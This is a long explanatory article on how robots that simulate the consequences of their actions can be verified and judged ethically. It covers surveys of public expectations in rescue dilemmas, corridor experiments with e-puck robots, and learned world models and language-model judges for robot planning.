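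Verification can also use probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, describes a method that checks a machine's decisions together with the uncertainty of its learned perception system. Researchers have applied it to mobile robots and to a system that monitors drivers' attention. The result is a probability, and its accuracy depends on how accurately they estimate how often the sensing fails.

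Another approach, which Bremner and colleagues suggested in 2019, is to monitor a proof's assumptions while the robot is running, so that it can react when it is no longer in a situation the proof covers. For the woman at the hole, a monitor that compared each forecast of her position with her actual position might have detected that the straight-line model was failing, though perhaps too late. A monitor that checked only for circles in the comparisons would not have helped her.

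Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, report on a workshop in which Dennis and Fisher took part. They warn that earlier verification can become invalid when a robot operates outside the assumptions behind it, and they recommend combining verification methods. In one case, a Bristol robot must check a person's gaze, hand position and grip before handing them a table leg. Researchers used formal proofs, simulated tests and physical trials, and used the results of each to improve the others. How to combine such results into one overall level of confidence remains an open question.

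A robot can also enforce rules as it runs. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a humanoid that helps diabetic patients with meals and exercise. Under one rule, the robot should show the next exercise after a minute's rest, or encourage the patient if they have done too few repetitions. If the patient has a physical problem, it should suspend the session and alert a nurse. A separate program checks these conditions and makes the robot comply. De Sanctis and colleagues report that it did so with negligible delay, both in simulation and on a real robot. But the robot still has to recognise that a patient is in pain, and if it doesn't, the program will make it continue the session instead of alerting a nurse.

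Like the trials, formal verification cannot establish whether the rules are good. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a proposal by Arkoudas and colleagues to test a machine by comparing its choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. The 2015 and 2019 studies did not make this comparison.

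## What people expect of a robot when someone is in danger

Proving that a robot follows its rules does not show where those rules should come from. The Bristol group took its rules from Asimov, but a designer could also ask the people who would live with the robot. Vanderelst and Willems reasoned that if most people agreed on how a robot should weigh its priorities, a designer could build those priorities in. If opinions varied widely, each user might have to adjust their own robot before it started work.

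Knowing what people expect of one another isn't enough, because they may want something different from a machine. Vanderelst, Jorgenson and Willems (2023), in *Are Robots to be Created in Our Own Image*, point out that work on ethical robots had assumed, without saying so, that people hold robots and humans to the same standards.

### Blame for acting and for standing by

Much of the research uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway wagon will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. In two online experiments in 2015, the psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues gave 316 people a version of it. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice the one person. Malle and Scheutz write in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* that people blame a robot more for letting four people die than for killing one to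 save them, but blame a human more for killing the one.

The evidence on blame is mixed. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) summarises the 2015 results as showing that people blamed the robot about equally whichever choice it made, with a reversal only in how wrong they thought each choice was. It also cites Komatsu and colleagues, who found that Japanese and American participants judged a robot more harshly than a human specifically for doing nothing. One explanation is that onlookers understand that a person may freeze from fear, but wonder why anyone gave the job to a robot that stands still.

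This gives some support to Asimov's clause about inaction. If people expect a robot to act even when acting kills someone, they would presumably expect it to act when doing so causes only a low-speed collision. But when Scheutz and Malle used a dilemma in which harming one person was the means of saving the others, participants thought acting was worse than doing nothing, for robots as well as humans.

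A robot's appearance may matter too. In the 2016 work by Malle and Scheutz, people blamed a robot more for standing by than for stepping in only when it did not look human. They judged a humanoid robot much as they judged a person. If that holds generally, an onlooker would blame an e-puck more for failing to step in than for stepping in, and might be more forgiving of a humanoid NAO that did nothing. Other researchers have found that a human-like face makes people judge a robot's decisions as less moral than the same decisions by a human, so it would be rash to choose a robot's body on this evidence.

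The NAO stopped carrying out an order so that it could keep someone from walking into danger, which raises the question of how people judge a robot's disobedience. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked participants about a military pilot, either human or artificial, who is ordered to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. Participants blamed the human more for disobeying than for obeying. They blamed the artificial pilot equally for either choice, and blamed it less than the human for disobeying. People may therefore allow a machine more freedom than a human to refuse an order, at least when obeying could kill someone.

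People also seem to judge machines mainly by results. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 randomised experiments from which researchers concluded that people look at outcomes when they judge a machine and give more weight to intention when they judge a human. This suits a robot that chooses by outcomes, but it weakens the defence that Bremner and colleagues offer for their robot, which is a proof that it ranks its options correctly given its beliefs. If a woman turns unexpectedly and falls into a hole, people may judge the robot by her fall even if its ranking was correct.

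### A lifeguard with time for one boat

In a trolley problem, saving more lives requires acting, so people who want a robot to pull the lever may care about the number of lives saved or may just dislike a robot that does nothing. Sundvall and colleagues separated these motives by making both options a rescue. In their scenario, two drunk men in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into cold water and drift apart. A lifeguard, human or robot, has time to save either the fisherman or the two drunk men.

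Eight experiments with 3,752 participants in all, together with a public web survey, varied who had caused the crash. Participants rated the lifeguard's choice on a seven-point scale. The main results were:

| Who caused the crash | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two boaters | 216 Finnish-speaking adults | People approved of the robot 1.0 point more if it saved the fisherman. For the human, the gap was 0.3, which could be chance. |
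| The two boaters | About 19,000 visitors to a Finnish broadcaster's website, asked only about a robot | Saving the fisherman scored 6.3, and saving the boaters 2.9. |
| Nobody (the motor failed) | The same survey | Saving the fisherman scored 4.9, and saving the boaters 5.1. |
| The fisherman | About half of 912 English-speaking adults | A robot that saved him scored 0.7 lower than a human who did. |
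| Everyone, or nobody | 915 English-speaking adults | A robot that saved one man instead of two scored 0.5 lower than a human who did. |

Participants cared much more about whether the people in danger were innocent than about how many were saved. When they judged a robot more harshly than a human, it was usually for making what looked like the worst choice, such as saving one guilty man and leaving two innocent ones. When the robot saved the two drunk boaters, English-speaking participants judged it no differently from a human, though a Czech sample of 811 rated it slightly lower. Pooled across the experiments, approval of the robot was about a sixth of a standard deviation lower than approval of the human. Because this difference is small, a designer could reasonably start from what people expect of a human lifeguard.

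A robot could misapply the participants' strong preference for the innocent, however tempting it may be for a designer to program it in. The participants had been told who was drunk, but a robot at the scene would have to work it out in seconds. A man steering erratically, for example, may be having a stroke. Emergency medicine generally goes by need rather than blame, partly because fault is hard to judge quickly.

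One experiment also shows why agreement does not make a rule right. It presented a choice between rescuing an innocent man and a guilty one, and varied the guilty man's social standing. The 446 participants condemned the guilty man's rescue even more when he was of high status. A robot that learned its rule from those ratings would let a rich man drown slightly more readily than a poor one for the same offence. Few of the participants would defend that if asked directly.

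### Choosing between two people in equal danger

None of these experiments included a choice between two equally blameless people, the dilemma that made the Bristol robots dither. There are four obvious rules for making that choice, but each has to be defended by argument because the experiments provide no evidence on it.

**Rescuing the nearest person first** requires only the positions that the robot already tracks, not information about who the people are, and a quick first rescue leaves more time for another. But it makes survival depend on where the robot is. A hotel robot that waits in the lobby would favour guests over the cleaners at the back of the building. It can also pick the wrong order, because the nearest person may have more time. Someone who is ten seconds from the edge can wait while the robot helps someone slightly further away who is four seconds from it.

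A **random choice** gives both people the same chance and ranks neither life above the other. It is also the only one of the four rules that can choose between two people who are alike in every respect. They nearly were in the e-puck trials, where "nearest first" would have depended on a few millimetres of tracking error. The robot must draw only once, or it would dither again. Choosing at random can save fewer lives, however. If one person has a 90% chance of surviving with help and the other 50%, and both will certainly die without it, a random choice saves 0.7 lives on average, whereas always helping the first saves 0.9.

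That is the argument for helping whoever is **most likely to be saved**. Sundvall and colleagues open their paper with the best-known picture of this rule, from the film *I, Robot*. A robot pulls a detective out of a sinking car and leaves a 12-year-old child to drown because the child is less likely to survive. The detective distrusts robots from then on. He has a moral objection, but the rule may also have a mistake in it, because it ignores what would happen to each person without help. Suppose the chances are these:

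| | Chance of survival with help | Chance of survival without help | Difference the robot makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Child | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The man is more likely to survive if the robot helps him, so a robot following the film robot's rule would choose him. The expected number of survivors would be 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Helping the child instead gives 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. A robot that simulates consequences is well suited to making this comparison because it already simulates what happens if it does nothing. But it would need to predict probabilities, and the Bristol robots predict only one outcome for each action.

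The last candidate is to help the **most vulnerable** person. If "vulnerable" means least able to escape alone, the calculation above already accounts for it and puts the child first. If it means that a child or a frail person has a stronger claim even when the robot could make the same difference to someone else, the rule adds a moral ranking. Many people would accept that ranking, but the robot would have to apply it from a camera image, and it might mistake a short adult for a child or fail to notice that a young man is blind. The NAO's accidental preference for slower people resembles this rule.

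The most defensible policy is probably for the robot to help the person to whom it would make the most difference, draw lots when the estimates are too close to separate, and then finish the rescue unless the situation changes substantially. Someone still has to decide which estimates count as too close. A robot that treats 0.31 as better than 0.30 assumes more precision than its sensors have, while one that draws lots between 0.6 and 0.3 will let people die for the sake of appearing fair.

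### When the person knows the risk

All these rules assume that the person wants to be saved. An adult may walk towards a hazard on purpose, to repair it or because she judges the risk worth taking. A robot that strictly followed Asimov's laws would keep blocking her even if she clearly told it to move, because the laws rank preventing harm above obeying orders.

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey about care by Vanderelst and Willems. They asked people about Annie, a patient who refuses her medicine, and described eight illnesses that she would develop as a result. None were fatal, and they ranged from almost harmless to severely disabling. For each illness, respondents ticked which of 12 robot actions they considered permissible. Six of the actions intruded on her privacy and six on her freedom, up to physically restraining her. Of the 304 people who completed the survey, the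 researchers kept the responses of 223, all in the United States.

For about half the combinations of action and illness, more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer. Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules from the results:

- Always repeat the request.
- Never physically restrain the patient.
- If the illness would be acute schizophrenia, always do something rather than nothing.
- If the illness would be severe, record the refusal and tell a doctor or someone the patient trusts.
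- If the illness would be less severe, never restrict the patient's freedom.

These rules go somewhat further than the answers. Respondents said what a robot was allowed to do, such as tell Annie's doctor, which is a weaker claim than saying it must. Agreement of 75% also means that up to a quarter of respondents disagreed. Respondents agreed least about restricting Annie's freedom when the illness was severe, which is where a robot would most need guidance. Their median age was 34 and few worked in health care, so most had probably never been in Annie's position or her nurse's.

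Even so, people's refusal to allow restraint fits other findings. Sundvall and colleagues report that Laakasuo and colleagues found people judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human one for medicating a patient by force. When the nurse respected the patient's refusal, people judged the robot at least as favourably as the human. People may therefore want a robot to step in more readily than a human when someone is unaware of a danger, but to be more reluctant to use force when someone has made a choice.

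Older people themselves have taken part in more open discussions. Draper, Hervé and colleagues collected views from focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, as part of a European project to design a robot companion for the home. Participants in such discussions have tended to put autonomy ahead of other values, except on some questions of safety. They preferred persuasion and compromise to having the robot enforce a decision, and an agreement with the provider before the robot arrives could settle some conflicts.

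A robot must be able to tell an informed choice from an uninformed one. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) distinguishes two ways autonomy can conflict with safety. A person may be entitled to decide without interference, however well meant, or may lack the physical or mental capacity to make a sound decision. A robot that tracks only position and speed cannot distinguish a resident with dementia who walks towards a staircase from a resident who has decided to risk the stairs. The survey about Annie does not address this difference, because it varied how ill she would become but not how well she understood her situation.

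John Stuart Mill considered nearly the same case in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill says, a bystander may seize him and turn him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, and the man is an adult who can think clearly, the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

A robot could follow Mill's advice by blocking the woman only briefly. It would call out while moving into her path, then stand aside once she confirmed that she knew about the hole. The NAO trials in which the robot called "danger!" come close to this, although there the robot stayed out of the way if it got the right answer. Moving before she answers matters because talking takes time. If the robot detects the danger ten seconds before she reaches the hole, and the warning and her answer take four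 seconds, only six are left. A slow robot that waited for her answer could no longer reach her in time if she didn't know about the hole.

The robot is justified in blocking her for longer if she is confused, drunk or very young, or if her fall might injure someone below. But even a short delay can do harm, for example if she is running towards the hole because her child is at its edge. A robot that simulates only her path will predict her fall and get in her way. Adding the child to the simulation would help, but a robot using the straight-line model would still treat her as someone walking into danger by mistake. It needs to estimate why she is going there, which no version of the Bristol design attempts.

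### How a rescue looks to an observer

Designers may also care whether people recognise what a robot is doing and find it natural. In a Bangor University doctoral thesis, *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters*, Headleand (2016) tested this with animated crowds. The characters fled a danger towards several exits, and some were injured. Egoists ignored the injured, altruists went back for them, and utilitarians helped when the group was doing badly but they themselves were not. Headleand made two versions of each type, one of which also imitated the effects of emotion on behaviour.

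In an online experiment, 51 people watched all six versions. They identified the type of character correctly 65% of the time without simulated emotion and 66% with it, where guessing would give 33%. Emotion therefore did not make the ethics easier to recognise. It did make the characters more believable, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Character | Average without emotion | Average with emotion |
|---|---|---|
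| Egoist | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Utilitarian | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Altruist | 2.7 | 3.1 |

A second experiment, with 78 people, added characters that had neither ethics nor emotion. These scored only 1.9 for believability, and the order of the other three stayed the same.

Participants found the altruists, the characters that behaved most like the Bristol robots, the least believable of the ethical characters. One complained that they "didn't protect themselves". People may doubt that a person in a panic would turn back, yet still want a robot to do it. Believability is a sensible aim for a film or a game, but a poor guide to what a rescue robot should do. Some participants found the unemotional characters robotic, and several others praised the emotional ones for seeming undecided, but indecision led to failed rescues in the e-puck trials.

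*When Robots Say No* (2025) comes closer to what a working robot would need. In one scene, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot either obeys, refuses while expressing worry that someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. Participants rate each response for appropriateness, safety, trust, empathy, risk and blame if something goes wrong. The researchers then fit a statistical model to the ratings and use it to decide when and how one of their simulated robots refuses. This is a practical way to build public opinion into a robot. But people may trust a robot tuned to sound worried more than the accuracy of its predictions justifies, since it would sound just as worried if it had misjudged the weight of the crate.

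### From written scenes to real encounters

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who read about a robot or watched animated characters on a screen. In some of the lifeguard experiments, participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on the story before answering, and the story described exactly what would happen under each choice. When a robot stops a woman in a corridor, she has neither that time nor that information. If the rescue works, she never falls, so she experiences only a machine getting in her way. People who judge machines by results could easily mistake a successful rescue for a malfunction, and might switch the robot off.

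A person may say in a survey that a robot should block her path, then push past it when it does. The surveys cannot show whether people would do this, and neither can the Bristol trials, because a second robot always played the person. There seems to be no published trial of a consequence-simulating robot with real people playing the person at risk.

Virtual reality is a safe way to start studying these expectations. Researchers already use it to study moral dilemmas that would be too dangerous to stage, and they have found that time pressure and the age of the victims affect what people choose. A volunteer in a headset could walk towards a virtual hole while a simulated robot moved in front of her. Researchers could record whether she stopped, walked round the robot or told it to get out of the way, and ask her afterwards whether it had helped.

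## From a small arena to crowds and homes

A robot in a hospital or a home will meet several people at once, and they will react to it. In the Bristol rescue trials, the robot had to predict only one or two proxy humans, each of which drove straight ahead until something blocked its way. Two other e-puck experiments, published in 2018, were closer to everyday conditions. In one, the robot was in a crowd, and in the other it met another robot that had its own consequence engine.

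### One predicting robot among five others

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) sent an e-puck with a consequence engine down a corridor 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. Five other e-pucks started at random places in the corridor and drove straight, turning only to avoid walls and each other. The researchers compare them to people walking while absorbed in their phones. The predicting robot had to reach the far end while keeping at least 22 cm from all the others.

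This experiment tested safety rather than ethics, since no robot was heading for a hole. Much as in the rescue trials, the engine gave each destination a base value, which was highest near the goal and close to the straight route. The simulation included the other robots bouncing off the walls and one another. If another robot came within 22 cm in the simulation, the engine subtracted a penalty about 100 times the highest base value, which in effect ruled the action out.

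Two shortcuts kept the computing within the half second available. One was an attention radius. The engine ignored destinations and robots outside an area around the predicting robot, and this area reached further ahead than behind, as it often does in prey animals. On average the engine ran only about nine simulations per decision. (The paper describes a grid of 18 destinations, though Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018) mentions 34 possible actions.)

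The other shortcut adjusted how far ahead the engine simulated, between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an action was safe in simulation, the engine simulated it 50% further ahead the next time. If it was dangerous, the engine cut the time by 20% and reran the simulation at once. Shortening the time helps because almost any path through a crowded corridor eventually leads to a close approach, so a robot that simulated far enough ahead would reject every action and stand still. With the shorter time, the engine disregards a distant danger until it is nearer, when the forecast is also more accurate.

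For comparison, the researchers ran the same robot without the engine. It drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. Each pair of runs began from the same arrangement, and the six robots swapped roles between pairs so that one unusually good machine could not distort the result. The researchers ran 54 pairs with real robots and 88 in simulation.

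| Average per run | Real, without prediction | Real, with prediction | Simulated, without prediction | Simulated, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time to reach the end | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Simulations per decision | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

For the real robots, this means another robot was too close for roughly 5 seconds of each run without prediction and about 0.6 seconds with it. That is a large improvement, but Winfield overstates it when he writes that the chance of a close approach "falls to zero". Even the simulated figure is slightly above zero, and it excludes the 10–20% of purely simulated experiments in which a robot got stuck on a wall or, rarely, on another robot.

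With prediction, the real robot travelled 37% farther and took 61% longer. The paper gives figures of about 30% and 50%, which fall between the real and simulated results. Scientific American also reported 50% more time. Time increased more than distance because the robot sometimes stops and waits.

Close approaches were rarer in simulation than in the real arena because the simulator that moved the robots also produced the engine's forecasts. The real robot also had almost ideal information, since its engine contained an exact copy of the other robots' program and a motion-capture system supplied every robot's position. Yet the share of time it spent too close to others was six times that of the simulated robot. Part of the error came from the motion-capture system, whose coordinates were rotated by about 3 degrees relative to the arena.

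The result also depends on how crowded the corridor is. Blum and colleagues found that without prediction, the danger rises steadily as the required distance grows. With prediction, the robot avoids nearly all danger until the gaps between the other robots become too narrow for it, after which it cannot avoid danger at all. In preliminary tests in this corridor, that limit was slightly more than 20 cm. A few more robots or a narrower corridor would lower it, and better predictions would not widen the gaps.

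### When both robots predict

The five robots in the corridor did not predict anything themselves. In the pedestrian experiment, two e-pucks approached each other head-on, and both had a consequence engine. Each used the straight-line model to predict the other's movement.

In four of five runs the two robots passed without trouble, usually because one turned aside first and the other then responded to its new direction. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would carry straight on, so both turned at the same moment into each other's path and made several more turns before getting past. Winfield compares this to the "dance" of two strangers on a pavement who both step the same way.

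Five runs are too few for a precise estimate of how often this happens, since the 95% confidence interval for one occurrence in five extends from below 1% to about 72%. A later series of simulated trials gave a rate between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10, according to Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018). In one of those trials, the robots got free only after each had turned five times, and Winfield wrote that his group was still trying to work out what ended the impasse. Blum and colleagues had expected noise to end such an impasse by making the two robots' situations slightly different.

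The straight-line model fails here because it leaves out the other robot's engine. If the simulation included that engine, the robot would have to simulate the other robot's 30 possible actions for each of its own 30. That makes 900 ten-second simulations, which would take 15 seconds at the e-puck simulator's speed of 600 times real time. If the simulated robot also had to model the first robot's 30 actions, there would be 27,000 simulations, which would take seven and a half minutes.

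A convention, such as always passing on the right, would take much less computation because neither robot would need to model the other's reasoning. A short random pause before each change of direction should also help, since whichever robot moved first would give the other a new direction to respond to. Committing to the first choice would stop a robot from dithering in a rescue, but it could make the repeated sidestepping worse here, because two robots that had chosen the same side would keep blocking each other.

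### How the number of futures grows

Simulating more robots takes little extra computation as long as each one can do only one thing. Blum and colleagues report that their simulator could handle many more robots with the same simple program with almost no extra computation. The amount of computation grows when the simulation includes people who might respond in different ways.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a robot considers 30 actions and that each person nearby might do one of three things, such as carry on, stop or step aside. To cover every combination, the robot has to simulate:

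number of simulations = 30 × 3ⁿ

where n is the number of people. With the e-puck's simulator and ten-second simulations, the cost grows as follows:

| People nearby | Simulations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 | 90 | 1.5 seconds |
| 2 | 270 | 4.5 seconds |
| 5 | 7,290 | about 2 minutes |
| 10 | 1,771,470 | about 8 hours |

The e-puck has half a second to run its simulations. With five people, it would need a simulator 243 times as fast, or 243 laptops working in parallel, which is feasible because the simulations are independent. But a sixth person would triple that number to 729.

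The table also assumes that everyone, including the robot, sticks to one choice for ten seconds. If the robot could change its action once halfway through, it would have 30 × 30 = 900 plans to test instead of 30. Blum and colleagues avoid this by simulating only one fixed action at a time. They say the growth in possible sequences is an unsolved problem that would prevent their design from scaling to robots with more complex behaviour.

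The robot can run far fewer simulations by treating people separately. It would simulate each of its 30 actions with each person's three responses in turn, which for five people takes 30 × 5 × 3 = 450 simulations and 7.5 seconds. But it would miss any harm that depends on two people at once, such as a man stepping out of the robot's way and knocking into a woman behind him.

The robot could also test each action against a random sample of, say, 20 combinations of responses, however many people there were. That would take 600 simulations, or 10 seconds on the laptop, which is still too slow, but about 20 laptops could run them fast enough. Sampling can miss rare events, though. If one combination in a hundred ends in a fall, 20 samples will miss it 82% of the time.

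### Four reasons a forecast can fail

Moving from an arena to a care home raises four difficulties, and faster computers help with only one of them, the number of futures the robot must simulate.

| Source of failure | Example | What could help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many futures | Five residents might each stop, turn or carry on | Faster computing, sampling, an attention radius | Better data about one resident |
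| A wrong model of a person | A man with a walking frame sits down where the robot predicted he would keep going | Data on how such people move, and checks of each forecast against what happens | More simulations with the same model |
| A person who reacts to the robot | A woman steps back as the robot approaches and loses her balance | Trials with volunteers, and slow, regular movements | Recordings of people with no robot present |
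| Harm that is not a matter of position | The robot keeps a man away from a wet floor, and he misses the medicine on the other side | Adding the harm to what the robot predicts and scores, and asking the person | A perfect forecast of everyone's path |

A robot can't easily make up for a wrong model of how people move by being cautious. It could allow for everywhere a person might go, but someone walking at 1.3 m/s can be anywhere within 13 m after ten seconds. That covers most corridors from end to end, so the robot would find every action dangerous and stop. Looking only half a second ahead reduces the distance to 65 cm, which is manageable but leaves no time for a rescue. The robot therefore has to judge which movements are likely. Blum and colleagues cite research in which simple rules reproduced how pedestrians move on a pavement or in a panicking crowd, and give this as a reason to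 begin with simple proxy humans. But those rules describe typical behaviour, and a rescue robot would be most useful to people who are confused, ill or unsteady, who may not move in typical ways.

**Reactions** make the forecast depend on the robot's own movements. In the corridor, the ideal was for the robot to avoid people without their noticing. But a rescue usually works only if the person responds, so the robot has to predict that response. Even a model fitted to real encounters could go out of date, because people get used to machines. Residents who find that a robot always gives way may stop moving aside for it, and the robot would then need to be ready for people who walk straight at it. (The researchers would also have to collect the data without letting an untested robot practise on frail people.)

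These simulations track only positions, so they leave out **harms such as fear and loss of privacy**. A robot that rushes at a frightened man and stops half a metre short of him gets a perfect safety score, because his simulated body is unharmed. If a robot follows a woman into the bathroom to be in the best place to prevent a fall, the simulator records that both are in safe positions but not that she has lost privacy.

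The missed medicine shows that a longer simulation would not be enough. At 600 times real time, the e-puck's simulator could cover the next 24 hours in 144 seconds per action, but the missed dose would still not register because the simulator has no variable for an illness, a dose or the time a dose is due. A designer could add these, but would then have to decide how much a late tablet matters compared with a possible fall, which data on how people move cannot settle.

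### Predictors that learn from video

Engineers programmed the Bristol simulators by hand. In 2018, Blum and colleagues wrote that learned models could not yet match the detail and precision of their simulator. Since then, other researchers have trained large world models, which learn from data to predict what a robot will observe next if it takes a given action. These models could in principle learn how people behave from examples, without a designer writing rules.

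In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a predictive model at Meta in two stages. In the first, a network learned to fill in hidden parts of the picture in more than a million hours of internet video. It predicted a compressed numerical description of the missing parts rather than their pixels, so it could represent things like the path of a moving object and leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

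The second stage added actions. The researchers kept the video network fixed and trained a smaller one, called V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm working at a table. Given the current picture and a movement of the arm, it predicts the description of the next picture. To set the arm a task, the user supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the planner scores each possible movement:

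score of a movement = difference between the predicted description and the description of the goal photograph

The planner tries 800 random movements, keeps those with the lowest scores, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes the lowest-scoring movement, and the process starts again from a new picture.

The arms were in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They picked up a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. When they had to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, they succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box, though for this task the researchers also supplied photographs of two intermediate steps. A competing system that learned by imitating demonstrations succeeded in 15% with the cup and 10% with the box. Each figure is an average over only 20 trials, and the researchers had to try several camera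 positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

Choosing each movement took 16 seconds, long enough for a person walking past to cover about 21 m. This was still much faster than planning with Cosmos, a model that generates full video of the predicted result and took 4 minutes per movement.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the same approach. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million for the predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC, and learned from 15,022 hours of video of 12 kinds of robot. Given a single photograph of the end result, it grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and moved one to a new place in 27%. The last figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65–80%, because this time the planner had no intermediate photographs.

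Zholus and colleagues also measured how prediction improves with the amount of computing used in training:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

L is the average prediction error, C is the amount of computing, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing. A curve fitted to the smaller models predicted the errors of the two largest quite accurately. Abilities also appeared in a regular order. In simulated kitchens, models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10²².

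On video from a real robot, E was about 0.2, and the researchers conclude that more computing would improve their models little with the present data and training method. Training the model to predict further ahead lowered E, so a better method can help where a larger model would not. Different data presumably can too.

Planning with the largest model takes "only several seconds" on a cluster of graphics processors, which the researchers say is not real time. A robot planning at that speed could tidy a table, but it would react too slowly to catch someone who trips.

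### What the goal photograph leaves out

Both systems predict the results of their actions, but they score those results only by how closely they match a goal photograph, with no term for anyone's safety. This could make them dangerous. If a child put a hand on the table and the goal photograph showed no hand there, a movement that knocked the hand out of the picture could score better than waiting. Neither paper reports a test with a person within reach of the arm.

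The training data would not help much either. Videos of robot arms handling objects may teach a model how a cup moves when a gripper pushes it, but they include few examples of how people respond when a robot approaches them.

The larger video network does learn something about people. Assran and colleagues tested whether it could predict a cook's next action from kitchen video recorded by a camera the cook wore. One second before an action began, the model gave its five best guesses from 3,568 possible actions, such as "wash sink". The correct action was among them 39.7% of the time, averaged across the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Accuracy fell when the model predicted further ahead.

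This prediction is much richer than a straight line because it covers what a person is doing as well as where they are going. But the robot planner does not use it. To protect the cook, a robot would have to combine her likely next action with each of its own possible movements and predict the result. One second is also very little warning, since many of these robots need several seconds to plan a single movement.

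V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA are also limited to predicting a single future for a given action. If a woman in a doorway is equally likely to go left or right, the model must predict one or a blend that matches neither. *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of world models, describes a variant that predicts probabilities for several futures.

 The survey, published in 2026, adds that researchers have so far verified this variant only in theory and in toy experiments.

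### A language model as the judge

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, let the user state the aim in words, which can express wishes that a photograph cannot, such as "don't put your fingers in the guest's water". Their system, FOREWARN, separates prediction from judgement, as the Bristol design does. A learned world model predicts outcomes, and a vision-language model (a language model that can also process images) judges them.

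The system works in four steps:

1. A program trained on human demonstrations proposes 100 ways for a robot arm to move, and the system groups them into six distinct plans.
2. The world model predicts the outcome of each plan over the next 64 movements, or about four seconds.
3. The language model turns each prediction into a sentence, for example that the robot grasps the cup by its handle.
4. The same language model compares the six sentences with the user's instruction and picks a plan.

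Wu and colleagues tested the system on picking up a cup of water for a guest, picking up a bag of crisps without crushing them, and moving a fork to a bowl hygienically. They then changed the instructions. In the cup task, for instance, the handle was now covered in oil, so the robot was supposed to grasp the rim.

They also tested a simpler safety filter that used the same world model but replaced the language model with a classifier trained to label each predicted outcome as a success or failure. The table shows success rates over 20 trials of each task.

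| System | Original instructions (cup, bag, fork) | New instructions (cup, bag, fork) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 30%, 20%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 30% |
| World model with a trained filter | 80%, 70%, 70% | 0%, 10%, 20% |
| World model with a language model as judge (FOREWARN) | 80%, 70%, 70% | 80%, 70%, 60% |

The filter did as well as the language model with the original instructions, but worse than no filter with the new ones, because it kept selecting for what had previously counted as success. A filter of this kind in a home would have the same weakness. If it had learned to favor standing close to a resident because this prevents falls, it would keep the robot close even to a resident who had asked to be left alone.

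The experiment also shows that the language model needs the world model. It described the results correctly only 37% of the time when working directly from the planned movements, compared with 82% when it used the world model. Nearly one description in five was still wrong, and the judge can only choose well if the descriptions are accurate.

FOREWARN comes closer than the photograph-based systems to considering people. Its judge can consider more than where people end up, such as whether a fork stays hygienic or a guest's water stays clean, because the instruction mentions these concerns. But the guest appears only in the instruction. The world model predicts what happens to cups, bags and forks, not whether the guest will reach for the cup at the same moment as the robot or flinch as the arm approaches.

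The same division of work could in principle deal with some harms that the Bristol robots could not represent. If another part of the system predicted that a man would miss his tablets, a language model might recognise that he should not. But such a system would be much harder to check. Engineers can read the e-puck's rule and test it on every combination of scores, whereas the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter language model are not written down anywhere. A person who wanted to misuse the robot also might not need to edit its code, because an ordinary sentence sets its goal.

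### Speed, and what to measure

FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to choose a plan. The world model makes all six predictions in only 0.1 seconds, turning them into sentences takes 1.3 seconds, and judging them takes 2.3. For the e-puck, by contrast, simulation took nearly all the time and scoring almost none. A faster predictor would therefore hardly speed up FOREWARN, and simplifying the judging would help more.

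| System | What it scores | Time per decision | Distance a person walks in that time | Does it predict effects on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor robot | Progress towards the goal, and distance from others | 0.5 s | 0.65 m | Only how close they come, using robots as stand-ins |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Match with a goal photograph | 16 s | 21 m | No |
| RoboJEPA | Match with a goal photograph | Several seconds | Several metres | No |
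| FOREWARN | Match with a written instruction | 3.7 s | 4.8 m | No, though the instruction can mention them |

The corridor robot is fastest partly because its world is simple, so the table does not show that hand-written simulators are better. Speed also matters less for some harms than others. A robot has several minutes to consider whether a resident is about to miss a dose, but a second or two at most to respond when she slips.

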